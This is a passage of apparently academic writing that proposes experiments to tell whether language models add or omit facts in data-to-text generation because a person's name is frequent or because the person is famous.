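The frequency-of-exposure hypothesis predicts a positive b. The input-sensitivity hypothesis predicts that a model will leave out or distort more of the supplied facts when the name is rare, even if the model has nothing stored about the person. Axelsson and Skantze found more omissions with fictional names, which would fit the second hypothesis, but they changed every entity in the graph, so they can't attribute the omissions to the person's name.

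A second set of fact sheets could give well-known people a wrong birthplace or profession. If the text contradicts the birthplace on the sheet, naming the person's real birthplace would be evidence of recall, whereas any other place would be an ordinary mistake. To measure tone, the researchers would replace the name with a neutral label before scoring the text, because a famous name may itself affect a sentiment classifier's score. They should also run the test with and without an instruction to use only the sheet, since this instruction removed most of the additions in the experiment by Tao and colleagues.

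The hardest part would be separating the effect of a name's frequency from the effect of one person's fame. Common full names such as James Smith could help, because they occur often but refer to many people. If a model adds facts because its training text contained a lot about one person, it should add few about James Smith. If the frequency of the name itself matters, the model should add about as many as it does for a celebrity whose name is equally common in the training text.
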